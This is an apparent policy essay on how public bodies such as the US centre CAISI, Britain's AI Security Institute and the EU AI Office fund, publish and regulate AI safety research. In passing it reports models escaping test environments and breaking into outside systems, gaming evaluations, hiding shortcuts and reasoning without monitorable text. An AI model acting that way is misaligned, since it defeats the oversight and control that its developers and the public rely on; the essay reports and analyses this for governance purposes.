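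Hardly any of this goes to alignment. In December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, for the Genesis Mission, its AI-for-science programme. Its nuclear security agency has worked with Anthropic on a filter that separates worrying questions about nuclear weapons from innocent ones. The filter, which was right 96% of the time in early tests, is useful against misuse but is not alignment research.

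One of the most relevant results came almost by chance, from a project meant to get better performance from a small model. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), including a researcher from Livermore, used Oak Ridge's Frontier machine to train a model with 3.5 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens of text. The model, described in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, does not need to write out its reasoning. It passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly, and its answers improve with more passes.

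Safety researchers worry about this design because a model that reasons without words leaves no text to monitor. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), Lu, Yang and colleagues used the public weights to look for hidden reasoning steps inside the model. They tracked its intermediate results on arithmetic problems through the repeated passes and found little sign of an orderly sequence that a person could interpret. If companies are moving toward this design, a small public model lets outsiders develop monitoring tools before they need them.

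The national laboratories can also host models trained by others. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to run one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists there and at two other nuclear weapons laboratories. The deal shows that a company will place a valuable model on a government's machine if it trusts the security. But this agreement was for scientific and security work, and hosting a model's weights doesn't by itself entitle anyone to inspect them. An agreement for alignment research would have to let researchers read and change the model's activations. A laboratory with guards and classified networks could protect the model better than a university can, but it would restrict what its researchers may publish.

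### A CERN for AI

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, lets European states share machines that none of them would build alone. Since the 2010s, several scientists and politicians have proposed a similar arrangement for AI. In the most ambitious version, governments would pool enough money to train frontier models in a public institution.

Researchers at a publicly funded laboratory could stop a training run to investigate a strange result, report a harmful mistake or repeat an experiment without considering the effect on a product launch. If countries shared the cost, each would also have less reason to wait for the others to pay for alignment research. A middle-sized country would no longer have to rely on American or Chinese companies for a model to study.

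The Centre for Future Generations, which has drawn up a detailed plan, estimated that a European-led institution would need €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years. That averages at least €10 billion a year, roughly what Anthropic alone spent last year. Canada and Germany's joint support for LawZero is much smaller, at up to C$300 million. The European Commission has used the CERN analogy for a much more modest scheme, RAISE, which began in November 2025 with €107 million to help scientists use AI.

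Besides its cost, a public frontier laboratory would add another competitor to the AI race, and its member states would want a return on their billions, most likely products and military advantage. Speed is also a problem. CERN's Large Hadron Collider was approved in 1994 and started up in 2008, while AI companies now replace their best models within months. An AI laboratory would also be less able to share its findings than CERN's physicists, who could share nearly everything because their discoveries had no direct commercial use and could not be used in attacks on targets such as power grids.

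A safety-only version avoids some of these difficulties. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes an "AI Safety Project" that would give leading researchers a great deal of computing power and access to advanced models without trying to build stronger ones. It would also be far cheaper. If each of 500 researchers cost $250,000 a year and needed as much again in support, the project would cost $250 million a year before large-scale computing, or $25 million for each of ten countries.

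Ho and colleagues point out that such a project could draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can influence how developers train the next model. This is a real drawback, but Resolution and AISI have hired from the companies too, and a project that also trained new people would partly make up for the loss. A harder problem is that a laboratory without a frontier model has to borrow one, and companies would worry about theft and about sharing secrets with an institution whose staff came from many countries.

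A secure site modelled on the Los Alamos arrangement might satisfy the companies, but it would still need the American government's consent, because most of the models are American. In September 2026 that government asked two companies to withhold new models from AISI, which tests models for a close ally. An international laboratory would be asking for much more than AISI was.

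## Who is free to publish

Researchers who find a fault in a frontier model often need permission to publish their findings. At a company, managers, lawyers and communications staff can delay a paper. At a public laboratory, senior officials can do the same, and sometimes another agency or the developer that provided the model can too. University researchers usually don't need anyone's approval.

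Selective publication can make models look better than they are. Suppose a laboratory runs 100 tests and 20 of them reveal a serious fault. If it publishes all 80 clean results but only 10 of the bad ones, readers will see a failure rate of 11% instead of 20%. Other developers will also go on making the mistakes that the 10 missing reports describe.

### What CAISSI published until mid-2026

Guidance on how to test was one of the two main kinds of work that CAISSI, the American testing centre, published while it was still called CAISI. For example, NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which covers tests that a computer runs and marks, was open for comment until March 2026.

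The other kind was evaluations of named models. In late 2024 the centre and its British counterpart jointly reported on their pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. Under President Trump, the centre's published evaluations have mainly concerned Chinese models. The first, in September 2025, found that models from DeepSeek had serious security weaknesses and repeated misleading Communist Party narratives about four times as often as American models did. Another, on DeepSeek V4 Pro, followed on 1 May 2026.

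Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that later that month the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The section had been one of the few places where outsiders could read about what the companies had agreed to.

### The reported halt

On 9 June, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's account, in which the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was one of those officials. The pause was to last while agencies carried out an executive order Trump had signed a week earlier. The centre would continue testing models and working with other agencies.

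The Journal linked the pause to fears that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Its sources also described a dispute over which agencies should review new models. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. She said Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

The executive order is public, but it told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* explains that the NSA also decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

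Classification explains why the NSA's results stay secret, but it explains a halt at CAISI less well, because NIST describes CAISI's mandate as leading "unclassified evaluations". Officials may have wanted time to check whether unclassified results were sensitive when read together, but they have not said so publicly.

The centre then published two more evaluations. On 17 July, CAISI (2026) released its findings on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In the full 21-page report, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged the model's overall ability similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. It also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models in the comparison.

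Six days later, CAISI and Britain's institute, UK AISI, published a joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes warned that the simulated network had no active defenders, so the result probably overstates what the model could do against a well-protected company.

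If the Journal's sources were right about June, then either the pause did not cover Chinese models or officials made exceptions.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro | The centre's own publication |
| May | Removal of web page on testing agreements | Press report |
| Early June | Instruction to pause reports on models | Unnamed sources |
| 17 July | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | The centre's own publication |
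| 23 July | Joint assessment of Kimi K3, updated 12 August | The two institutes' own publication |
| October | Guidance on incidents with AI agents | The centre's own publication, with two other agencies |
| 24 November | Draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps its users | The centre's own publication |

On 8 November, the Associated Press reported, in an article that ABC News carried, that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". The AP stated this as fact. It attributed a different claim, about the centre's informal reporting to the White House, to two anonymous former officials.

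The AP's wording is too broad, because the centre was still publishing guidance. In October it had issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, which covers cases in which AI agents take significant actions without instruction and break their operators' limits. This subject is close to alignment, and the last of the document's ten recommendations to companies is to share information publicly. Two weeks after the AP's article, NIST requested comments on another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

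In early December, however, the newest model evaluation in NIST's list of AI news was still the Kimi K3 report. The list is incomplete, since it leaves out GLM-5.2, but it fits the AP's account that the centre no longer reports on how safely particular systems perform. Anyone can check that gap, but the explanation for it, an instruction from the White House, still rests mainly on the Journal's unnamed sources.

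The direct loss to alignment research is small, because the centre had mostly tested capabilities and safeguards. But those tests can uncover alignment failures by accident, as happened with the break-ins of 2026. In August, outside researchers reported that Kimi K3 had escaped a test environment and reached the open internet. If the centre's staff saw an American model do the same, the public might not hear about it from them.

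### Questions from Congress and a lawsuit

Members of both parties have objected. The Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and the White House's science adviser on 26 June, asking them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He supported the NSA's role and agreed that advanced models posed real security risks. But he argued that published findings help other researchers build better tests, and that the DeepSeek reports had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models.

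The AP wrote that Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. In his letter to the commerce secretary, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna asked for the specific reasons behind the removal of the web page, the block on model reports and the departure of two directors, and set a deadline of 1 September. He also asked whether the centre would test future Chinese models for propaganda. Under the administration's own AI Action Plan of 2025, the centre was supposed to study this and publish the results "as appropriate", which leaves officials free to decide not to publish.

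The government has said little in public. When the AP asked about the centre in November, the White House did not answer its specific questions, but pointed to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers.

A lawsuit by the non-profit Protect Democracy, seeking documents about the government's unpublished framework for testing models, has produced little more. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported the group's allegation that the secrecy could hide corruption. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but by early November the Office of the National Cyber Director had declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

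Cairncross leads the office that refused, and without the framework outsiders cannot tell what, if anything, the government has promised companies about keeping results private. The refusal does not prove corruption, and the lawsuit concerns the framework, not the centre's reports.

### What AISI publishes and what it keeps private

Britain's AI Security Institute has become more willing to name models. When it published test results in May 2024, it referred to the models only by colours, such as Red and Purple. Readers could see that some models were better at hacking than others but could not tell whose they were. By 2026 the institute was naming models in its sabotage tests and in its reports on its own July incident.

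Some of the institute's findings help governments and companies that have no access of their own. In July 2026, it estimated how far open-weight models trailed closed ones at hacking. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes the institute describing this as its "first public analysis" of the question.

The Kimi K3 report does not name the American models it compares with the Chinese one. It describes them only as "the most cyber-capable U.S. models", which completed an average of 28.5 steps of the simulated attack. The American centre's report on GLM-5.2, released the week before, had named GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, but those were older models, whereas the Kimi comparison used the strongest American ones with their safeguards switched off. The institutes gave no reason in the report for leaving out the names. They may have owed the developers confidentiality or wanted to avoid telling criminals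 which model to steal.

AISI has published full reports on only some of the models it has tested. Other results appear in the system card of the model's developer, which decides how much to include. A summary there gives readers some information, but they cannot tell what the developer left out.

The institute also tells developers privately about weaknesses in their safeguards so that they can fix them, and it briefs officials on new capabilities. Confidentiality is sensible in both cases, because a method for getting round a model's refusals is dangerous until the developer has fixed the flaw, and ministers sometimes need a warning before the evidence is good enough to publish.

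It is less clear whether developers can demand changes to AISI's reports or delay them. Anthropic and AISI released their analyses of the July incident on the same day, so they presumably discussed the timing, but they reached different conclusions about newer models. This is some evidence that Anthropic did not control AISI's conclusions, at least in a case that was already public. It is weaker evidence about findings that only the company and the institute know of.

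British freedom of information law is of limited help to outsiders. It applies to AISI because the institute is part of a government department, but departments can withhold information that a company supplied in confidence, or whose release would harm commercial interests or national security. Information about a developer's unreleased model could fall under all of these exemptions. Parliament exempted the research funder ARIA from the law altogether.

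### Review inside companies

Companies have the most to publish and the most reasons to withhold it. Kalkar and colleagues point out that frontier developers largely decide what to test, who tests it, what to release and how to interpret the results. Strauss and colleagues write that companies are keeping more of their findings internal.

One of the best-documented disputes over publication began at Google in 2020. Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, had written a paper with colleagues and outside academics on the dangers of large language models. Google told them to withdraw it or remove its employees' names. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said in a published email that the paper ignored too much relevant research, including work on reducing the harms it described. Gebru lost her job in the dispute. Google said she had resigned, and she said she had been fired. The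 paper appeared at a conference the next year.

Because the paper had outside co-authors, Google could remove its own name but could not suppress the work. A company can suppress a paper written entirely by its employees, and the public may never learn that it existed.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter reviews, including a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic. Unnamed current and former researchers told the newspaper that the company had also blocked a paper comparing its Gemini model unfavourably with a rival on capability or safety. Google DeepMind replied that its policy updates preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws.

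It is normal for a company to protect its commercial lead by embargoing ordinary technical advances. But the same embargo on a safety finding can leave rivals exposed to a problem for six months, long enough for several new models to come out.

Google has also published results against its own interest, including its account of the accidental penalty that taught a model to hide its shortcuts. Anthropic went further when it withdrew its milder explanation of the 2026 break-ins. These cases show that company researchers can get embarrassing work through review, but not how often such work fails to get through, since the public sees only the successes. It would help if companies recorded each safety study in a register before they knew its result. Medical researchers adopted such registers because drug companies had been publishing their favourable trials more often than the others.

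### The terms attached to access

Strauss and colleagues report that academics who work with a company typically need its approval before publishing. It is hard to know how often companies have refused, because Strauss and colleagues give no count and most of the contracts are private.

Many American universities turn down contracts that let a sponsor veto a paper, and allow only a short delay for the sponsor to remove confidential information or apply for a patent. This policy protects researchers less when a company can offer its model to someone else. A professor who wants complete freedom to publish can study an open-weight model, or test a closed one as an ordinary customer, but will have more limited access to the strongest models.

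Independent institutes face the same trade-off, but their terms can improve. Anthropic could veto one of METR's reviews, but METR was free to disclose anything the company removed from a later one. That freedom is valuable even if nobody uses it, because a company that cuts an awkward finding risks a public argument about it.

The evaluators whom companies are starting to embed may be less free, given the early disputes over whether they can publish. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) argued that safety claims still rely "entirely" on tests by the companies or by evaluators they select. That overlooks AISI and everyone who studies open models, but it fairly describes much of the evidence on unreleased models.

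Kalkar and colleagues propose reporting the results in different detail to different audiences. The company and an oversight body would receive the full report. Standards bodies would get anonymized findings pooled from many evaluations, and the public would get a statement of what the evaluators tested, the overall result and its limits. The company could dispute the findings but not suppress them. If it withheld information, the evaluators could conclude that they had too little evidence to judge the model, rather than pass it.

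This would be more useful to an auditor than to an alignment researcher, who needs transcripts and details of the method to understand why a model cheated. The public statement would not contain these. Still, the public would learn more about American models from even a short statement than it now learns from CAISI.

### When secrecy is justified

Other sciences have had to decide which findings are too dangerous to publish. In 1940, American physicists agreed to hold back papers on nuclear fission in case they helped Germany build a bomb. The secrecy probably slowed rivals, but it also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed that the subject had vanished from American journals and concluded that the United States was working on a weapon.

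Biologists later tried a narrower approach than a total ban. In 2011 a US advisory board asked two teams studying how bird flu might spread between mammals to publish their conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. The board changed its mind after seeing revised papers, and both appeared in full in 2012. Scientists still disagree about that outcome, but the original request would have let the teams warn of the danger without explaining how to reproduce their experiments.

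Most alignment findings are warnings, such as a report that a model sabotaged its work or recognised a test. They are of very little use to criminals, but other developers can use them to check their own models. The case for secrecy is much stronger for a working attack on a model's safeguards, a reliable way to plant a hidden trigger, or a study that reveals which step in making a weapon an AI system helps with most. Computer security researchers commonly tell the maker about such flaws first and publish after a fixed period, often 90 days. The deadline stops the maker from using secrecy to avoid fixing the flaw.

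Alignment researchers have another reason to keep some material private. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a model may learn to recognise a published test. Researchers can avoid this by publishing the method and the results but holding back some of the test questions. The Kimi K3 evaluation used both public and private tests.

Openness also has limits as a remedy. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six ways of overseeing AI, from software used in criminal sentencing to AISI's tests. He argues that disclosure works well when the obstacle is a trade secret but much less well when a model games its own evaluation. His ratings are one person's judgement, as he acknowledges, but the distinction is useful. Publishing a misleading test result does not make it accurate, but it lets researchers outside the government look for the mistake.

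The United States has had a rule for such cases since 1985, when President Reagan issued a directive on federally funded basic research at universities and laboratories. Under the directive, results should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and the government should classify them where national security requires control. Classification has many faults, but unlike an informal instruction to stop publishing, it requires an official to make a decision under written rules. CAISSI's July reports gave success rates for Chinese models without including instructions for an attack, and the centre could report on American models in the same way.

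## How ties to regulators and ministers affect the research

A laboratory that is free to publish may still withhold findings if it fears losing access to a company's next model or annoying the minister who funds it. Legal powers over companies might remove the fear of losing access, but might also make companies more secretive.

### Why companies might confide in a laboratory without powers

A company that can choose whether to share an unreleased model will weigh what it gains from a test against what the test might cost. Under the EU's AI Act, a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to 3% of that, or €600 million. If it sees a 1% chance that a voluntary test will lead to the maximum fine, the test has an expected cost of €6 million, and the company will decline unless it values the results at more than that. A laboratory that can't fine anyone removes this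 cost. After several tests without leaks or trouble, the company may share more, such as a version without safeguards.

A legal duty to share information gives AI developers a financial reason to comply. But a law can require only what its drafters thought to list. It can't make an engineer mention, for example, that a model behaved strangely in the third week of training, and alignment researchers often need such hints to know where to look.

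Aviation offers some evidence for this argument. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report safety problems, including their own mistakes, and promised them limited immunity. Many pilots didn't trust the FAA because it could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead, and it has since received well over a million.

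For AI, the best test would be to compare how one company responds when a regulator and a laboratory without regulatory powers ask for access to the same model. If Google gave AISI a new model's written reasoning but gave the EU's AI Office only its answers, the argument would gain support. It would lose support if companies refused laboratories without powers as often as they refused regulators. Such comparisons are hard because, as RUSI notes, companies set the terms of access ad hoc for each outside group. In one case that counts against the argument, OpenAI withheld GPT-5's reasoning from AISI, which had no power to punish it.

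### Why dependence might soften the findings

A company can capture a laboratory without bribing or threatening it, because the laboratory wants early access to the next model and the company decides whether to give it. The researchers know this when they report on the current model, and some may also hope to work for the company one day. They may choose milder wording, drop a test the company considers unfair, or pick a safer question next time. They could defend each of these choices, and outsiders never see the report they would otherwise have written.

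Laboratories and ministries can depend on companies for knowledge as well as access, because officials who can't interpret a model's behaviour themselves have to ask the people who built it. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that technical expertise in advanced AI was concentrated in a handful of companies and that the government was "playing catch-up" (CNAS, 2025).

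Car safety testers need less cooperation from manufacturers than AI testers need from developers. An Associated Press article carried by ABC News contrasts AI testing with the work of the US road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. The agency buys many of its test cars from ordinary dealers, so a manufacturer can't withhold the next model after a bad result. AI testers can similarly pay to use a released model, but they can't buy early access or access to the weights.

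A regulator with strong legal powers can still depend on the companies it regulates for technical knowledge. The FAA could ground any American airliner, yet it let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

It would be good evidence for the capture argument if a company cut off a laboratory after a harsh report, or if a run of official reports were less critical than outsiders' tests of the same models. Continued access after harsh reports would count against it. AISI published damaging findings about Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's Astra, and both companies still work with it. Anthropic did leave AISI out of its tests of Mythos 5.1, but the White House had asked for new models to be kept from British testers, so this is poor evidence of retaliation. None of this rules out a less visible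 kind of capture, in which researchers soften a report before anyone else reads it.

### Britain and the calls for a legal footing

In April 2024, five months after the Bletchley Park summit, Politico reported that most leading developers had not yet given AISI early access to their models. By the end of 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models, although Parliament had passed no new law requiring developers to give it access.

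The growth in access may owe something to trust, but companies also knew that a law might come, and the British record doesn't show how much each contributed. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference that he would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding. He also wanted to turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. Two years later the agreements were still voluntary.

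People who want a legal footing for AISI may want different changes. Parliament could write the institute's tasks into statute, as the bill in Congress would do for CAISI, which would place little burden on companies. It could also require developers to share their models, which would be a greater burden. Or it could make the institute independent of ministers, as Kyle proposed. Independence has become more important since the institute moved into the Cabinet Office, because readers now have more reason to wonder whether its findings are shaped to suit the prime minister.

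A national lab could have some legal power over companies and still keep much of their trust. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, can subpoena records and witnesses but can't fine an airline or write a rule. A British law could give AISI a similar role by requiring developers to give it access and having a separate body enforce that requirement. A company would then risk a penalty for hiding a model but not for what AISI found in it. Companies would still be somewhat wary, because other regulators could act on a published finding, but the researchers would no longer depend on their goodwill for access.

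Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute (AISI) as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew louder. Campaigning for powers over the companies whose models it borrows would be risky for AISI, so others will probably have to argue for those powers.

### What the EU's AI Office can do and has done

The EU's AI Office can already compel companies to cooperate. Its enforcement powers over developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties.

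| Article of the AI Act | Power | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Requests to more than 30 developers |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | None |
| 93 | Order a developer to reduce risks; restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None, though a spokesman has mentioned recalls |
| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

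In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, describes the AI Office as having been "very cooperative" before August. The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of models that pose systemic risk. According to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026), one set of requests concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Another concerned copyright and transparency, and went especially to developers that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the office. If that is right, companies now have a practical reason to cooperate early, and the office's powers may be helping its informal relationships.

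In September a journalist asked the Commission about the summer's incidents with AI agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considered it new that the Commission publicly linked a possible recall to specific incidents.

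The office had looked much weaker in July, when two OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. That was about two weeks before the powers took effect, so it isn't a fair test of them, and the next serious incident will be a better one.

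The office is short of people to use these powers. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, about a third of AISI's technical staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* summarises a report by the policy group Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office's workload has also grown. Since 27 July, it alone has overseen AI products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

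Enforcement has brought researchers some money. The EU's AI Office put out a €9.08 million tender for technical help in assessing risks, split into six contracts averaging about €1.5 million. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* lists the tender's five risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; wider social harms; and loss of control, which is close to alignment. For each risk, the contractors must work out with the office how harm could come about and where to set the thresholds, then build tests. A regulator has to do this before it can tell a company that a model is too dangerous, so enforcement has created demand for research that might otherwise have waited.

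However, the office wants to keep some of the results to itself. The European Commission's tender, *Technical assistance for AI safety*, calls for new evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission". Secrecy keeps the tests out of training data, but it also stops university researchers from checking whether the tests measure what the office thinks they do.

The office has found other ways to bring in scientists. It appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser, and a panel of 60 independent experts advises it on general-purpose models (European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026)). Under the AI Act, the panel can formally alert the office to a model it suspects of posing a systemic risk. But the office contains both an AI safety unit and a regulation and compliance unit, according to its European Commission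 page. A developer that tells the safety unit about a strange result therefore has to assume the enforcers will hear of it.

So far, the research has gained funding but become somewhat less open. The effect on access is still unknown, because the office has not yet published an evaluation that used its power to demand access to a model. If it does, and it sees the model's written reasoning or activations, the argument that companies share such material only with bodies that cannot demand it will look much weaker.

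### Export controls and review before release in the United States

The US government has more practical control over frontier models than the EU, although it has no comparable law. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary framework for reviewing such models. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners' use of Fable 5. Anthropic had to withdraw the models from the public and restored them 19 days later, on 1 July.

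The government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 rather than banning it. On 26 June, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and on 8 July the administration cleared a broad launch. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI objected even as it complied, writing that such a process should not "become the long-term default". The White House described its control over the companies' lists of early partners as voluntary, but people familiar with the matter disputed this to CNBC, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026).

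In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps amount to licensing in practice. He points out that the government now influences the standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. A company that has seen a rival lose its product for 19 days will not treat the next request as optional. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He objects mainly to the lack of published rules, court review or a role for Congress.

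People with different politics have reached similar conclusions. The Foundation for American Innovation called the result an involuntary licensing regime in *What Should Be Done* (2026). In *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute worried about the treatment of "politically unfavored actors", a reference to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic.

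The argument against the label is that a licence is normally based on a law, and Just Security argues that courts would immediately block a mandatory permit system without one. This is a good reason to think the June order could not create a licence by itself. It is less reassuring about export controls, which are based on a statute, or about requests that no company wants to refuse.

Test results can now delay sales, which is the important change for researchers. CAISSI has no formal power over any company, but a worrying result from its testers could reach officials who do. American companies therefore have the same reason to be guarded with CAISSI as European companies have with the AI Office. They may also become more careful about what they publish. The process that led to the June order began in April, when Anthropic announced how good Mythos was at hacking. Another company might conclude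 that Anthropic should have said less.

Pressure may also improve the government's access. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). But outsiders can't check what this access has achieved, because the framework is still secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, Lawfare, October 2026) lists basic points that remain unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments.

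The order also concentrates on cyberattacks, so a company that wants quick approval will focus on showing that its safeguards stop hackers. It has less to gain from showing officials that its model pursues the intended goals, though the break-ins of 2026 may have changed some minds. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained that officials had hired none of the experts needed and were running an "almost vibes-based system" (PYMNTS). In such a system, good alignment research could easily not affect whether a model is released.

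### CAISSI's reporting line

CAISSI is still formally part of the Commerce Department. Reuters, citing The Information, reported in October that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials six months earlier to help manage it. They were Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The three senior CAISSI officials the administration planned to move to the White House would report to them. The two former officials cited by the AP described the wider arrangement as informal.

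Supporters of the change think it could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible, because CAISI is a small part of a standards agency and has to compete with the National Security Agency and others for a say in decisions about frontier models. Staff who report to the White House can get a warning about a dangerous model to the people who could act on it. A White House official told The Information that there had been coordination problems, which a shared chain of command might reduce.

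Critics fear that officials will alter or mute findings to please the technology industry or the president. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the AP she hoped such institutions would have "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". Informality makes the problem worse, because Congress has no document specifying who may stop a report. If Lutnick, Kratsios and Cairncross disagreed about publishing a result, outsiders would not know whom to hold responsible.

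The evidence so far favours the critics. CAISSI stopped publishing model evaluations, as they would have predicted, and unnamed sources attributed the halt to Cairncross and other officials. The gains supporters expected have not appeared, since the centre still has a $10 million budget and no permanent director. But only a few months have passed, and a larger budget or a frank report on an American model would change this assessment.

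OpenAI has also asked for a stronger CAISI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the company's proposal to make CAISI the government's main body for evaluating frontier models and measuring how far they can improve themselves. The proposal would also turn some existing and pending state laws into federal law and then stop states from adding their own. The company may sincerely want better testing, but it would also prefer one small federal centre to a dozen state regulators. A larger budget would make CAISI a more capable tester, but some readers would trust its reports on OpenAI less if OpenAI's lobbying had won that budget.

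### AISI's letter to the prime minister

On 29 November 2026, the two directors of Britain's AI Security Institute sent a four-page letter on its findings to the prime minister, Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham cited it the next day before the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions prime ministers, and his office published it that afternoon at his request.

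The directors were firmest about the state of alignment research. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as writing that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. They also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. These claims about missing guarantees and evidence are compatible with AISI's own tests, in which models did not spontaneously sabotage safety research, because a model can behave well in hundreds of scenarios without any guarantee that it always will.

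They went further on self-improving AI, reporting that companies increasingly use AI to build their next models and that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". They noted that OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares. That shows heavy use, but not that the agents could run the research alone. The figure also came from OpenAI, an example of how AISI depends on the companies for knowledge.

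Their conclusion was more cautious. They wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that AI could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it if development continues on its current course. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) shows that Burnham read this sentence to the MPs with the uncertainty included. His own language was stronger. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the official account of the day, quotes him calling the moment "a dangerous tipping point" and does not include the phrase about high uncertainty.

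Burnham used the letter to support his plan for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which he wants members of the G20 group of large economies to agree. Britain will lead the group in 2027. He proposed four guardrails. The first is that AI should do what people want, and that people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and step in, which is close to a definition of alignment. The others cover openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for the public good. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

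In the same appearance he discussed a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Investigations were still under way, but he said the attack's speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it. Nothing he said suggested that an AI system had escaped anyone's control. But the attack made the subject feel urgent, and someone who followed only the news could easily have mistaken it for proof of the directors' warning about control.

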